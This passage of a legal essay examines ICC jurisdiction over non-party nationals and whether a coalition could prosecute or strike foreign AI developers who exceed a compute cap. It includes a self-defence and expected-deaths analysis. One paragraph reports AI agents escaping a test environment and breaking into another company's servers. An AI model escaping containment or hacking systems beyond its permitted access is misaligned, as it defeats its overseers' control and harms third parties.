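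The most influential case for the court's jurisdiction is a 2003 paper by the international lawyer Dapo Akande, *The Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court over Nationals of Non-Parties*. Akande distinguishes between placing an obligation on a state and trying its nationals. He also draws on treaties against crimes such as hijacking and hostage-taking, which allow a party to prosecute a suspect found on its territory even if the suspect's own country never joined. The United States, for example, convicted a Lebanese man, Fawaz Yunis, of hostage-taking, although Lebanon was not a party to the treaty on that crime. Akande argues that states already delegate jurisdiction to one another in this way, and that earlier international tribunals tried people without their governments' consent.

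Morris had interpreted the same treaties differently. In her view, the states that joined them were only proposing that every state should be able to try these crimes, and the proposal became law to the extent that other governments went along with it. Lebanon, for example, did not protest the prosecution of Yunis. The Rome Statute contained a similar proposal, but the United States objected immediately.

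### The rejoinder from Sekulow and Ash

The American lawyers Sekulow and Ash (2020) answer Akande point by point in *The Issue of ICC Jurisdiction over Nationals of Non-Consenting, Non-Party States*. They call the distinction between a state and its nationals "contrived", because a state consists partly of its people and is never separate from them. Both worked for the American Center for Law & Justice, a conservative legal organisation, and Sekulow was also counsel to President Trump.

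If trying a state's national always meant imposing on the state, no country could try a foreign tourist for theft without asking the tourist's government. But Sekulow and Ash accept that a foreign state may try Americans in its own courts for serious crimes committed on its soil. Their objection must therefore be to the international court.

Akande's critics have stronger arguments about the precedents. They say that the treaties against terrorism concern trials by states, and that a state joining one does not need another state to delegate powers to it, because all states have equal authority. The earlier tribunals relied on consent or on the Security Council. Akande is right that states prosecute foreigners without asking their governments, but it does not follow that a treaty-based court may do so. These replies weaken his claim that customary law already allowed such courts to try non-parties'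 nationals. They do not show that any rule forbids it, so the dispute returns to *Lotus* and the question of who bears the burden of proof.

Sekulow and Ash also point out that in 2020 about two-thirds of the world's people lived in countries outside the court, including China, India, Indonesia, Russia and the United States, even though its 123 parties made up nearly two-thirds of the world's states. This is strong evidence against a new custom. It matters much less if the court is using the jurisdiction its parties have long had over their own territory, because they do not need India's permission to try crimes committed there.

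They add that even if a new custom did exist, the United States would be exempt as a persistent objector. But an objection made in 1998 could exempt the United States only from a rule that was new then, and states' jurisdiction over crimes on their own territory is far older. The US objection was also narrower in 1998 than it later became. Scharf points out that at the Rome conference the United States was willing to let the court try non-parties' nationals for genocide without their governments' consent.

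### Whether a state can hand over only what it has

If member states delegate their power to the court, the court should inherit the limits on that power, which is awkward for its supporters. Roman lawyers expressed this principle as *nemo dat quod non habet*, meaning that nobody can give what they do not have.

Michael Newton, an American law professor, applied the maxim to the court in 2016. Countries that host foreign troops often sign agreements leaving criminal jurisdiction over those troops to the country that sent them. Afghanistan had such an agreement with the United States, and Newton argued that it could not give the court a power over American soldiers that it had already given up.

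Carsten Stahn replied in the same journal that such agreements restrict what a state may do with its jurisdiction but do not abolish it. Afghanistan's criminal law still applied on Afghan soil, and murder by an American soldier there was still a crime. Afghanistan had promised only not to prosecute, just as a landowner might promise a neighbour not to build on a field but still own it. On this view, an earlier agreement might make it difficult for Afghanistan to arrest an American and hand him over, but the court would still have jurisdiction over the case.

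Stahn's distinction is persuasive where a state has full authority over its territory and has agreed to make an exception. It also prevents two governments from limiting an international court's jurisdiction through a private bargain. It is harder to apply if the state never had the power, because the promise then has nothing to restrict.

Casey and Rivkin (2003) raise a related objection in *The Limits of Legitimacy*: a delegate normally acts for whoever appointed it, but the court chooses its own cases and takes no instructions from the state where the crime took place. They conclude that the court acts on its own behalf and so cannot simply rely on that state's authority. Defenders of delegation can reply that judges have to be independent, and that an arbitrator's independence does not undo the state's appointment. Even so, a court that nobody can instruct fits the ordinary idea of delegation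 rather poorly.

### Conferred powers and a common right to punish

Some of the court's defenders have therefore looked for another source of its power. Sadat (2023), in *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court*, argues that states confer new powers on international courts, rather than lending them part of their own jurisdiction, because they want courts to do things that states cannot do themselves. France cannot judge a boundary dispute between two other countries in its own courts, but it can help to create an international court that will. Once created, such a court is independent, and its founding treaty sets its limits. Sadat, who advised the ICC's prosecutor on crimes against humanity for ten years, thinks this is how most international courts already work.

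The theory avoids Newton's objection because the founders need not have held the power they confer. But most of Sadat's examples involve states that agreed to be judged. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the parties to its convention. These examples show that states can jointly create new powers over themselves, but not that sixty states can create powers over the citizens of a sixty-first. If they could, a treaty might do indirectly what the third-party rule prohibits.

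Sadat's theory needs a further justification for covering nationals of non-member states, and the nature of the crimes may provide one. The theory applies only to crimes under international law, so a group of countries could not use it to create a court to try foreigners for ordinary theft. It also requires a fair trial and draws on Akande's idea that states may act collectively to protect interests of the international community as a whole.

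Under a third theory, the court's power comes from the international community. On this view, genocide is an offence against everyone, so the right to punish it (*ius puniendi*) belongs to the community of states, and the court exercises that right on the community's behalf. Human Rights Voices associates this theory with the German lawyer Claus Kreß and contrasts it with the approach of the court's prosecutors, who have relied on jurisdiction delegated by the parties.

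The community theory explains better than the delegation theory why a government has no legitimate interest in shielding a national who has committed genocide, but it has more trouble explaining Article 12's consent requirement. If the right to punish belongs to everyone, it should not matter whether the killing took place in a state that had joined the court. Scharf suggests that the drafters saw consent as a political concession rather than a legal requirement. This is plausible, given Germany's proposal, but it means the theory describes a power the court mostly does not use.

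The theory also needs an account of who may act for the community. Morris raised this problem about treaties said to bind everyone because they serve humanity. People disagree about what serves humanity and who should bear the burdens, and calling a treaty universal does not resolve either disagreement. Most of the world's people live in states that have not joined the court, which makes it somewhat harder to argue that the court acts for all of them, although many of those states' governments agree that genocide is a crime.

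Cormier (2020), in *The Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court over Nationals of Non-States Parties*, considers the community theory but bases the court's power on two more ordinary grounds. Member states delegate to the court their jurisdiction over crimes committed on their territory, and a country's UN membership implies its consent when the Security Council refers a case. Together, these grounds cover almost every situation in which the Rome Statute gives the court jurisdiction. This seems the safest foundation because it requires states that have not joined the court to accept very little that they had not already accepted. Difficulties remain where the state on whose territory the crime took place has less power than usual.

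### Palestine and the Oslo Accords

Palestine became a party to the Rome Statute in 2015, but Israel is not a party. Under the Oslo Accords, which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization concluded in the 1990s, only Israel may try Israelis for crimes in the occupied territory. On Newton's view, Palestine therefore had no jurisdiction over Israelis to give to the court. On Stahn's view, Palestine had agreed not to use its jurisdiction but could still delegate it. A critic could answer that Stahn's view assumes Palestine had full authority before the accords, which Israel denies. Under the conferral and community theories, the accords do not affect the court's power, though someone would still have to decide whether Palestine was a state that could join.

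In February 2021 a majority of the court's pre-trial judges held that its territorial jurisdiction covered Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, but they left the Oslo argument for later. In November 2024 the judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. They said the court did not need Israel's acceptance because it could act on the basis of Palestine's territorial jurisdiction, and they dismissed Israel's challenge as premature.

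The Appeals Chamber reversed that dismissal in April 2025, finding that the pre-trial judges had not properly addressed Israel's argument that it was entitled to bring the challenge. It sent the matter back to them without deciding whether the court had jurisdiction. In July 2025 they refused to withdraw the warrants while the challenge was pending. The episode gives some support to a modest version of Morris's complaint, that a state whose official conduct is at issue may deserve an early hearing on jurisdiction even if it has no right to block the case.

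### Heads of state

A sitting head of state is normally immune from prosecution in another country's courts, even for grave crimes. In 2002 the International Court of Justice applied the same protection to serving foreign ministers, ruling that Belgium had broken the law by issuing an arrest warrant for the Congo's foreign minister. Ukraine's courts therefore cannot try President Putin while he is in office, so on a strict reading of delegation, Ukraine has no such power to pass on to the International Criminal Court. Stahn's distinction may help here too, because immunity usually stops a court from using its jurisdiction but does not remove it.

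In May 2019 the court's Appeals Chamber held that customary law gives heads of state no immunity before international courts. The case concerned Jordan, a member that had failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, during a visit. In October 2024 pre-trial judges applied the same approach to Mongolia, another member, which had received Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, the month before. They held that members must arrest even the leader of a country that has not joined the court.

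Sadat thinks the conferral theory supports the court's decisions on immunity, and it fits them better than simple delegation. An international court can try a president because it is not one state judging its equal. The same feature worried Morris, who thought an international verdict did more harm to a state because it did not come from an equal.

The argument still leaves a problem for a state asked to make the arrest, such as Mongolia, which is Russia's legal equal and owes it an immunity that Russia never agreed to give up. The judges answered that this immunity does not apply when a member state acts on the court's behalf. If they are wrong, the Rome Statute cannot remove the immunity, since Mongolia cannot cancel a duty to Russia by making a treaty with other countries. The theory also depends on which bodies count as international courts, since two or three governments could hardly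 remove a rival president's immunity by setting up a tribunal and calling it international.

According to *The Delegation Theory and the International Criminal Court's Jurisdiction* (2025), the proceedings against Putin and Netanyahu have turned the source of the court's power into a concrete legal dispute. They also show how the theories can differ. Delegation most easily explains why a non-party state's ordinary soldiers may face trial, but it needs a further argument to explain why that state's president may.

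### Crimes that cross a border

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Myanmar has not joined the court, but Bangladesh has. The soldiers' violence took place in Myanmar, so Article 12 initially seemed not to apply.

The court's judges ruled in September 2018 that it could have jurisdiction over deportation. Deportation means forcing people across a border, so the crime is not complete until the victims enter another country. The judges held that the court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of one, takes place on a party's territory. Other judges authorised a full investigation in November 2019, and five years later the prosecutor requested a warrant for Myanmar's military leader, Min Aung Hlaing.

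The ruling fits the delegation theory quite well. Many countries prosecute crimes that begin abroad and end on their soil, and the *Lotus* judgment relied on a similar idea. Bangladesh could itself have claimed jurisdiction over the deportations, so it had a power it could delegate to the court. The conferral theory permits the same result, but the judges still have to base it on the text of Article 12. Under the community theory, it should not matter whether a crime crossed the border, and only the treaty's terms stop the court from trying every atrocity in Myanmar.

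A harder question is how much of a crime has to happen on the party's territory. According to Scharf, American courts have claimed jurisdiction over drug offences committed entirely abroad if the offenders meant to distribute the drugs in the United States. A court that followed this approach could have jurisdiction over a foreigner whose conduct only had, or was meant to have, harmful effects in a party's territory. The Myanmar ruling did not need to go that far, because crossing the border is an element of deportation. The cost to Bangladesh of feeding the refugees, by contrast, is only a consequence of the crime. If soldiers murdered villagers who never left Myanmar, no element of the murder took place in Bangladesh, so Bangladesh's membership gives the court no jurisdiction over it.

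## Whether the criminal-court argument extends to AI developers

Suppose the coalition wants to try people for training models above its cap, including citizens of State N who work for developer D. It could set up its own court or ask the International Criminal Court to prosecute this as a new crime. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce (2025) thinks that anyone designing an AI treaty should study the existing court closely. Weapons treaties mostly regulate governments, but private companies are likely to do much of the work on AI, and the court is the leading example of a treaty body that enforces international rules on individuals. Pearce does not claim that the model fits AI neatly. The court's founders meant it for people who commit atrocities, while D's engineers may have harmed nobody.

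### Where the training takes place

Case A meets the territorial condition because the computation happens in a party's data centre, even if D's engineers never leave N. In the Rohingya case, the court's judges required only part of the crime to take place on a party's territory, and here the main part does. The host country could prosecute the engineers under its own law, so on the delegation theory it can delegate that power to a court.

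The host will not always need a court, because it can switch off the machines. A court would be more useful if the run had already finished, or if the host was reluctant to prosecute a valuable customer. Pearce suggests that an AI treaty could borrow the principle of complementarity, under which the International Criminal Court leaves a case to any state with jurisdiction that is genuinely pursuing it. But N also has jurisdiction over its own citizens. It could open an inquiry, find that the engineers had obeyed N's law and close the case. The judges would then have to decide whether the inquiry was genuine.

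In cases B and C, the training takes place in N. In case B, D bought its chips from parties, but supplying the chips does not give them jurisdiction over the training, any more than making the knife gives Germany jurisdiction over a stabbing in Brazil. The coalition would have to argue that a danger felt on its territory counts as conduct there.

### Effects and dangers abroad

Under the effects doctrine, a state may apply its law to something done abroad that has effects on its territory. If a man fires across a border and kills someone, the country where the victim was shot can try him. The *Lotus* judges accepted Turkey's jurisdiction on this basis.

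AI systems can cause harm of this kind. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, a news report on a bill in the US Congress, describes an incident in July 2026 in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents under test in N did the same to a company in a party's territory, that party would have a good claim to jurisdiction over the break-in. It might still struggle to convict anyone, since nobody at D had intended it. The claim also would not give the party a general right to punish large training runs.

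In cases B and C, D's model has not yet harmed anyone. Intention can sometimes make up for a missing effect, as in the American cases about drugs meant for the United States, but D's engineers intend no harm. They are like a man who carelessly stores explosives on his own land near a border. He puts his foreign neighbours at risk, but he has had no effect in their country and intends none.

The coalition could say that the risk is itself an effect. It would then have to show that the risk exists, which N disputes, before its court had jurisdiction. The judges would probably settle this themselves, because international courts decide the limits of their own jurisdiction, as Sadat notes. N could reasonably worry about judges the coalition had appointed.

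The protective principle may suit the coalition better. Morris lists it among the usual grounds for criminal jurisdiction, along with territory, the nationality of the accused, universality and, with less support, the nationality of the victim. It lets a state punish certain acts abroad that threaten its security, such as counterfeiting its currency, even before the forged notes circulate within its borders.

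But unlike a forger, who attacks a particular country's money, D is not aiming at any country, and any danger threatens N as much as anyone else. If a general danger were enough under the protective principle, a country that had given up nuclear power could prosecute the engineers who run reactors in a neighbouring country. N would arguably have a better claim under that principle than the coalition does, since coalition officers who planned a strike on D's data centre would be aiming at N.

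There may be other grounds. Morris quotes the jurist F. A. Mann, who thought that a state's criminal jurisdiction depends on how close and legitimate its interest in the facts is. On that view, every state has a very strong interest in preventing human extinction. But if every state has the same interest, the coalition is in effect claiming universal jurisdiction, which depends on how the world regards the act.

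### Fair warning

The International Criminal Court tries acts that governments had already recognised as crimes, and training a large model is not one of them. Some theories of the court's power therefore do not extend to AI developers. If states may jointly give a court new powers only over crimes under international law, they cannot yet give one power over AI training. Nor can a court punish a developer on behalf of the international community for an act the community has not condemned.

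The delegation theory depends less on the nature of the crime, because a state can try a foreigner for breaking any of its criminal laws on its territory. The Rome Statute already contains offences that custom did not allow every state to try, such as, according to Morris, the conscription of child soldiers. So parties could make large training runs a crime in their own law and delegate those cases to a court. But they can delegate only the jurisdiction they have, which normally ends at their own borders.

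Criminal law must also give fair warning. People should be able to find out beforehand that an act is a crime, and courts should not punish them under a rule made afterwards. A soldier who massacres villagers can hardly claim he had no warning. In case A, D's engineers chose to use a data centre in a party's territory and could have looked up the local law. In cases B and C, they work at home with their government's approval. They have probably heard of the cap, but knowing that other countries forbid something does not make a person subject to their laws. If it did, people would have to obey every foreign criminal law they had heard of.

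The cap in the superintelligence draft creates a further difficulty because the technical body can lower it immediately, so a training run that was lawful when it started could become criminal before it finished. The coalition could solve this fairly easily by exempting runs already under way when the cap is lowered from prosecution, even if it still ordered them to stop.

Dangerous AI is harder to criminalise without a numerical threshold. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence in the United States, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that could easily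 be modified to do so, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Banning models by their traits is a real problem because a developer often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until after training it. A limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, would give developers much better warning, since they can calculate the total before they start. But it would also criminalize people who trained harmless models above the limit.

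### Proposals for an international crime

The bill would create a crime only under US law, although it would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Gizmodo considers the bill very unlikely to pass under the current administration. A few writers have proposed international crimes that might cover AI.

The political theorist McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposes a crime of "postericide", which means intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. A person could be guilty even if nobody died. Most of her examples concern the climate, but she names AI among the possible causes of catastrophe. She says existing international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment, although the offence of torture also punishes conduct regardless of its outcome. National law has many endangerment offences.

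Her analogy is to drunk-driving law. A prosecutor need only show that the driver's blood alcohol was over a limit, not that the driver nearly hit anyone. Lawmakers chose that limit by looking at how often drivers at various levels cause deaths and deciding how much risk to accept. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could work the same way, and D could not defend itself by proving that its own model was safe.

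Blood alcohol limits rest on the records of many accidents, but there are no such records of training runs for the coalition to rely on. McKinnon does allow for dangers whose probability nobody can calculate. She follows the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that we may ignore exact probabilities if the possible loss is massive, the cost of prevention is not excessive and the likelihood passes a certain threshold. To pass Shue's threshold, people must understand well how the loss would come about, and the conditions for it must be building up. McKinnon puts AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change, so AI may fail the test she adopts unless research explains the danger better.

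Recklessness is also difficult to prove. On McKinnon's account, reckless people are aware of an impermissible danger and go ahead anyway. A chief executive who has publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, and then orders a bigger model, would be easier to convict than one who sincerely thinks the risk is nonsense. The distinction makes some sense, but it might discourage companies from studying or discussing the dangers of their own models.

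The campaign to make "ecocide" an international crime offers another way to define recklessness. *200 Words to Save the Planet* (Mackintosh 2021) presents a definition by a panel of lawyers, which covers unlawful or wanton acts by people who know there is a substantial chance of causing severe environmental damage that is also widespread or lasting. "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would clearly be excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. An AI version would let D argue that better medicine justified the risk. That would be fairer to D than a fixed cap, but criminal judges would have to weigh a technology's benefits against a danger that experts cannot measure.

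*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a treaty against "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity. Governments might accept this more readily, since few would defend a right to destroy humanity. But it would not cover developers who are merely careless, such as D.

None of these works proposes making it an international crime to train a model above a fixed size. Pearce thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court at all, and accepts that people may see such development as far less heinous than genocide. Even if states agreed on an AI crime, they might not apply it to outsiders. The 1948 Genocide Convention provided for trial by a future international court but, as Morris points out, only for parties that had accepted that court's jurisdiction.

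### Companies and governments

The Rome Statute covers only natural persons. A French-led proposal would have let the court try organisations too, but the drafters left them out after a heated debate. The court therefore could not try D itself unless a new treaty allowed it. It might be able to try D's managers, because the statute also covers people who order a crime or help to commit it. The person who approved the training run would be the obvious defendant. McKinnon expects that only groups such as multinational companies and states could commit postericide, so prosecutors would have to work out which individuals were responsible. She notes that this difficulty arises in nearly all international trials.

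A company can keep operating after its managers are imprisoned, so an AI treaty would probably need to penalize companies too. Pearce cites the European Union's AI Act, under which a developer can be fined 35 million euros for a prohibited system. The bill by Sanders and Casar would impose a "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo explains as forced closure and legal dissolution. A coalition court could not dissolve a company that exists under N's law. It could ask the parties to seize D's property on their territory, but D may have none there in case C.

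Suppose that N's defence ministry ordered and paid for the training run. Morris's objection about official acts is then strongest. N does not deny the run and sees nothing wrong with it, so the judges could not convict D's managers without deciding that N's policy on AI was criminal. Morris notes that the International Court of Justice refuses to hear a case if the legal interests of a state that has not consented would form its "very subject matter". A criminal court does not have to follow that rule, but N could fairly object that its policy should not receive less protection because the defendant is an engineer.

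A trial would also threaten N's secrets. Morris warns that a government may have to choose between revealing sensitive information in its defence and risking a guilty verdict. To show that D's model is harmless, N might have to hand over the model and explain how D trained it, which are the secrets its rivals would most like to have.

Scharf answers Morris that a state has no exclusive right to try its nationals for what they do abroad. This answer works in case A, where the host could have tried D's engineers itself, but fails in cases B and C because the engineers did nothing abroad. The parties to the Rome Statute were most cautious about aggression, and a government's AI programme resembles that crime more than it resembles the murder of prisoners.

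### Treaties to prosecute or extradite

The coalition could do without an international court by copying the treaties on hijacking and hostage-taking. A state that has joined one of these treaties and finds a suspect on its territory must prosecute the suspect or extradite them to a country that will, even if the crime took place elsewhere. Under a similar AI treaty, D's engineers would risk arrest whenever they attended a conference or changed planes in a member state.

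The best-known precedent for using such a treaty against a national of a state that hasn't joined it is *United States v. Yunis*. Yunis, a Lebanese national, helped hijack a Jordanian airliner in Beirut in 1985. American agents later lured him onto a boat and arrested him in international waters. Lebanon had joined the convention on hijacking but not the one on hostage-taking, and American courts convicted him of both crimes.

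According to Morris, the prosecutors did not argue that the hostage treaty by itself gave them power over a Lebanese citizen. They argued that hijacking and hostage-taking were so widely condemned that any country could punish them, and pointed out that 143 nations had signed the hijacking convention. Their other argument was that Americans were among the victims. Neither argument would work against D, since most governments have not condemned large training runs and D's training run has had no victims.

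Morris doubts that a treaty can create universal jurisdiction. To show why, she imagines a treaty that lets every party try thieves from any country, even for thefts unconnected to that party. Countries outside the treaty would object immediately, and she thinks their objection would succeed. They tolerate the treaties on hijacking and hostage-taking because those crimes are serious, concern every state and are hard to control without international cooperation.

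Like hijacking, training a very large model is certainly hard to control without cooperation, and if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it concerns every state even more. But Lebanon gave up little by staying silent about Yunis, because it was not defending hostage-taking as government policy. N, by contrast, has approved D's work and would protest at the first arrest.

Writing in 2001, Morris knew of no government that had protested against a prosecution under the terrorism treaties, so past practice did not show what happens when a government objects. Even if Akande reads these treaties correctly, they are a weak precedent for arresting people for acts in their own country that their government allows.

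Such arrests would also invite retaliation, since N could pass a similar law and detain the coalition's engineers. The coalition could get much of the same effect without criminal jurisdiction by refusing visas to D's staff, because a state is generally free to decide which foreigners it admits.

### What the parties could prosecute

In case A, the host country may prosecute D's engineers if it made such training a crime before the run began. Scher and colleagues rely on legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research, and a party could attach criminal penalties to them. Holding the trial in the host's own courts would avoid the dispute over delegation. If the engineers were working for N's government, they might claim immunity for official acts, and N would have a stronger reason to demand a diplomatic settlement.

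In case B, the training itself is out of reach, but the purchase of the chips may not be. If D told the exporting country that the chips were for weather forecasting, at least part of that deception took place there, and the country could prosecute it under ordinary laws on fraud or export controls. Any sentence would be for lying about the chips. If D bought them openly, before there were any restrictions, there would be nothing to prosecute.

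In case C, the parties have no sound basis for trying N's citizens unless states come to accept dangerous AI development as an international crime. They do have jurisdiction over their own citizens anywhere in the world. France, for example, could make it a crime for French engineers to work on training runs above the cap, and could prosecute one who had joined D in N. Such laws might hinder D a good deal if it depended on foreign experts, but they would not stop a project that N could staff with its own people.

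## Preventing harm as a ground for acting without consent

In case C the coalition has no sound legal basis for trying developer D's engineers, but it may not need one. People can protect themselves from a danger without having authority over whoever creates it. If a man's chemistry experiments might blow up the street, his neighbours may stop him even though he never agreed to follow their rules. Applied to D, the argument has three premises:

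1. D's training run imposes a grave risk on people in other countries, who never accepted it.
2. People may use necessary and proportionate means to protect themselves from such a risk.
3. Governments may use those means on their people's behalf.

If all three are true, the coalition may stop D whether or not State N has agreed to anything. N's complaint that the limit was imposed without its consent also counts against N, because D would be endangering billions of people without their consent.

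The coalition would gain no authority over N by acting in defence, just as a passer-by who takes a drunk driver's keys gains no authority over the driver. It would have to show that each new project in N was dangerous, and N would have no duty to obey the cap in the meantime.

A standing policy of defence can become a form of government. A coalition that threatens to attack any data centre hosting a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP has made a rule for the whole world and attached a penalty to it. To justify this purely as defence, the coalition would have to show that every run above the cap is dangerous enough to warrant an attack. It is hard to believe that D's run is that dangerous, since it is no larger than the one that produced gpt-oss-120B.

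### A danger that is not yet imminent

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher McMahan distinguishes pre-emptive defence, against an imminent attack, from preventive defence, against a more distant threat. Most legal systems forbid individuals to use preventive force. One explanation is that an imminent attack is good evidence of coming harm, while a distant threat is usually speculative. On that view, timing matters only as evidence of how likely the harm is, and a distant threat could in principle be more certain than an immediate one.

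McMahan illustrates this with a patient who will be completely paralysed in about a week. An enemy has announced that he will kill the patient then, and has written out the plan in detail in his diary. The police don't believe the patient, and there is no other hospital to go to. McMahan thinks the patient may kill the enemy now, although the attack is days away.

The coalition could argue that it is in the patient's position. D's run may take months and do no harm by itself, but once a dangerous model exists, people can copy it, and nobody may be able to stop a superintelligence. So the coalition might have to act early or not at all. But it doesn't have evidence like the diary, only forecasts that experts dispute, and the developer intends no harm.

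### Weighing a strike against the risk of war

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. They call this unacceptable and point out that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But the estimate covers future advances in AI as a whole, and D's model is a small part of those advances. If the danger were spread evenly over a thousand training runs like D's, each would carry a risk of about 0.01 per cent.

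A strike has risks too. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that bombing the data centre would remove only half the danger, because N might rebuild in secret. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. If the strike has a 1 per cent chance of starting one, it causes 10 million expected deaths (the number killed multiplied by the probability), rising to 100 million if the chance is 10 per cent.

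| Chance that D's run leads to catastrophe | Expected deaths a strike prevents | Expected deaths it causes, at a 1% risk of nuclear war | Expected deaths it causes, at a 10% risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1% | 40 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 10 million | 100 million |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the strike saves more lives than it takes under either assumption. At 1 per cent, whether it does so depends on how likely N or an ally is to retaliate with nuclear weapons. At 0.01 per cent, the strike does far more harm than good. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent, the strike breaks even at a 0.25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

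These figures compare a strike with doing nothing, but defence must also be necessary. Suppose N would admit inspectors, and that this would remove 40 per cent of the danger with no risk of war. Only the further 10 per cent that a strike would remove then counts in its favour. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, that further reduction would prevent 8 million expected deaths, fewer than the strike would cause. In case A no strike could be necessary, because the host country can switch off the machines. In case B the parties could at least stop supplying chips first.

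The arithmetic also makes strikes on weak states worryingly easy to justify. If N had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, the main danger might be a 10 per cent chance of a conventional war that killed half a million people, or 50,000 expected deaths. A strike would then pass the test at a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe but fail at 0.001 per cent, and no forecaster can distinguish the two. Adding up deaths also counts people the coalition kills the same as people it fails to save. On most moral views, killing needs a stronger justification, so a slightly lower expected death toll should not be enough.

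### Who may be attacked, and who decides

A calculation of this kind leaves out what the people under attack have done. McMahan (2007), in *Tanner Lecture Commentary*, argues that punishing someone who has committed no crime is unjust, even if the only purpose is to prevent future harm. He sees a similar idea behind classical objections to preventive war. D has at least begun its training run, but if the danger lies in a much larger model that somebody may build later, D has not yet created that danger. The technicians and guards who would die in an air strike are responsible for even less. Cyber sabotage that kills nobody would be much easier to defend.

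The coalition can justify the strike by a principle only if it would accept others applying the same principle. McMahan makes this point about the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, which rested on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent wars of aggression and its threats. Critics replied that all three charges also applied to the United States. If a run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough to justify bombing, a frightened government could have justified bombing OpenAI's data centres in 2025. The coalition can answer that its members have now given up such runs. This makes its position fairer, but the United States would be unlikely to concede that it had been a legitimate target before.

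States also make mistakes, and they tend to regard any threat they face as unjust. McMahan accepts Michael Walzer's worry that permission for preventive war would encourage unnecessary wars, and concludes that such a war is only very rarely justifiable. Dipert (2021) uses game-theoretic simulations to argue that a general permission would not lead to more wars. But such simulations depend on what the modeller assumes states know about one another, and in N's case the two sides disagree about whether the danger exists at all. Shue (2005) asked whether the American policy of pre-emption made the world safer or more dangerous. The same question applies to the coalition's policy, because other governments would respond to it, perhaps by hiding their data centres.

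Under Kofi Annan, its secretary-general until 2006, the UN said that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refuses to authorise force, there is by definition still time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to reconsider force later. A training run that lasts months leaves time for a hearing, even if the coalition objects that, with AI, later could be too late. China and the United States each have a veto on the Council, but acting together they would not have to fear each other's, and they could reasonably be expected to persuade the other members.

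### The duty not to harm other countries

International law already limits what N may let D do. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farmland across the border in the United States. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury of this kind in another state, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The International Court of Justice has since recognised that customary law requires states to prevent significant environmental harm across borders, and this duty binds N even if N has not signed a treaty.

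The duty requires reasonable care, or "due diligence", rather than a guarantee against harm. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm nearly describe D's case, because they cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. A state must assess the risk, require prior authorisation, and notify and consult the countries that might suffer. If the consultations fail, it may still go ahead with the activity, as long as it takes those countries' interests into account. The articles cover only harm through physical consequences, so lawyers would probably dispute whether they apply to software that escapes over a network.

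If the duty does apply to AI, N would breach it by letting D proceed without any assessment of the danger or by refusing to discuss it, but not merely by exceeding the coalition's cap. Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life that no legitimate aim, such as medical research or national defence, could justify a loss of control that ended humanity. This seems right about the catastrophe itself, but it doesn't determine what chance of catastrophe a state may accept.

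Even a clear breach would not entitle the coalition to bomb N. A state harmed by a breach may demand that it stop, claim compensation and take countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful), but countermeasures must not involve force.

### Self-defence under the UN Charter

The UN Charter prohibits force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on this right bears the burden of justifying itself to the Security Council, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026).

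Lawyers disagree about how early the right of self-defence begins. Middle East Eye sets out three positions described by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic. The strictest lets a state respond only after an attack has occurred. The middle position also lets it forestall an imminent attack. The most permissive lets it deflect threats further in the future, a view most international lawyers consider untenable. Many governments accept the middle position, but in a 2026 article Middle East Eye notes that others, especially in the Global South, reject self-defence even against an imminent attack. The International Court of Justice has never formally settled the matter, according to the Law Gazette.

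The usual test for imminence goes back to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers now understand imminence differently. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), the military lawyer Michael Schmitt defends a "last window of opportunity" test. It allows a state to strike before an attack is close in time if three conditions hold:

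- The adversary has irrevocably committed itself to attacking.
- It has the capability to attack, or in Schmitt's view may be about to acquire it.
- The state must act now or lose the chance to defend itself effectively.

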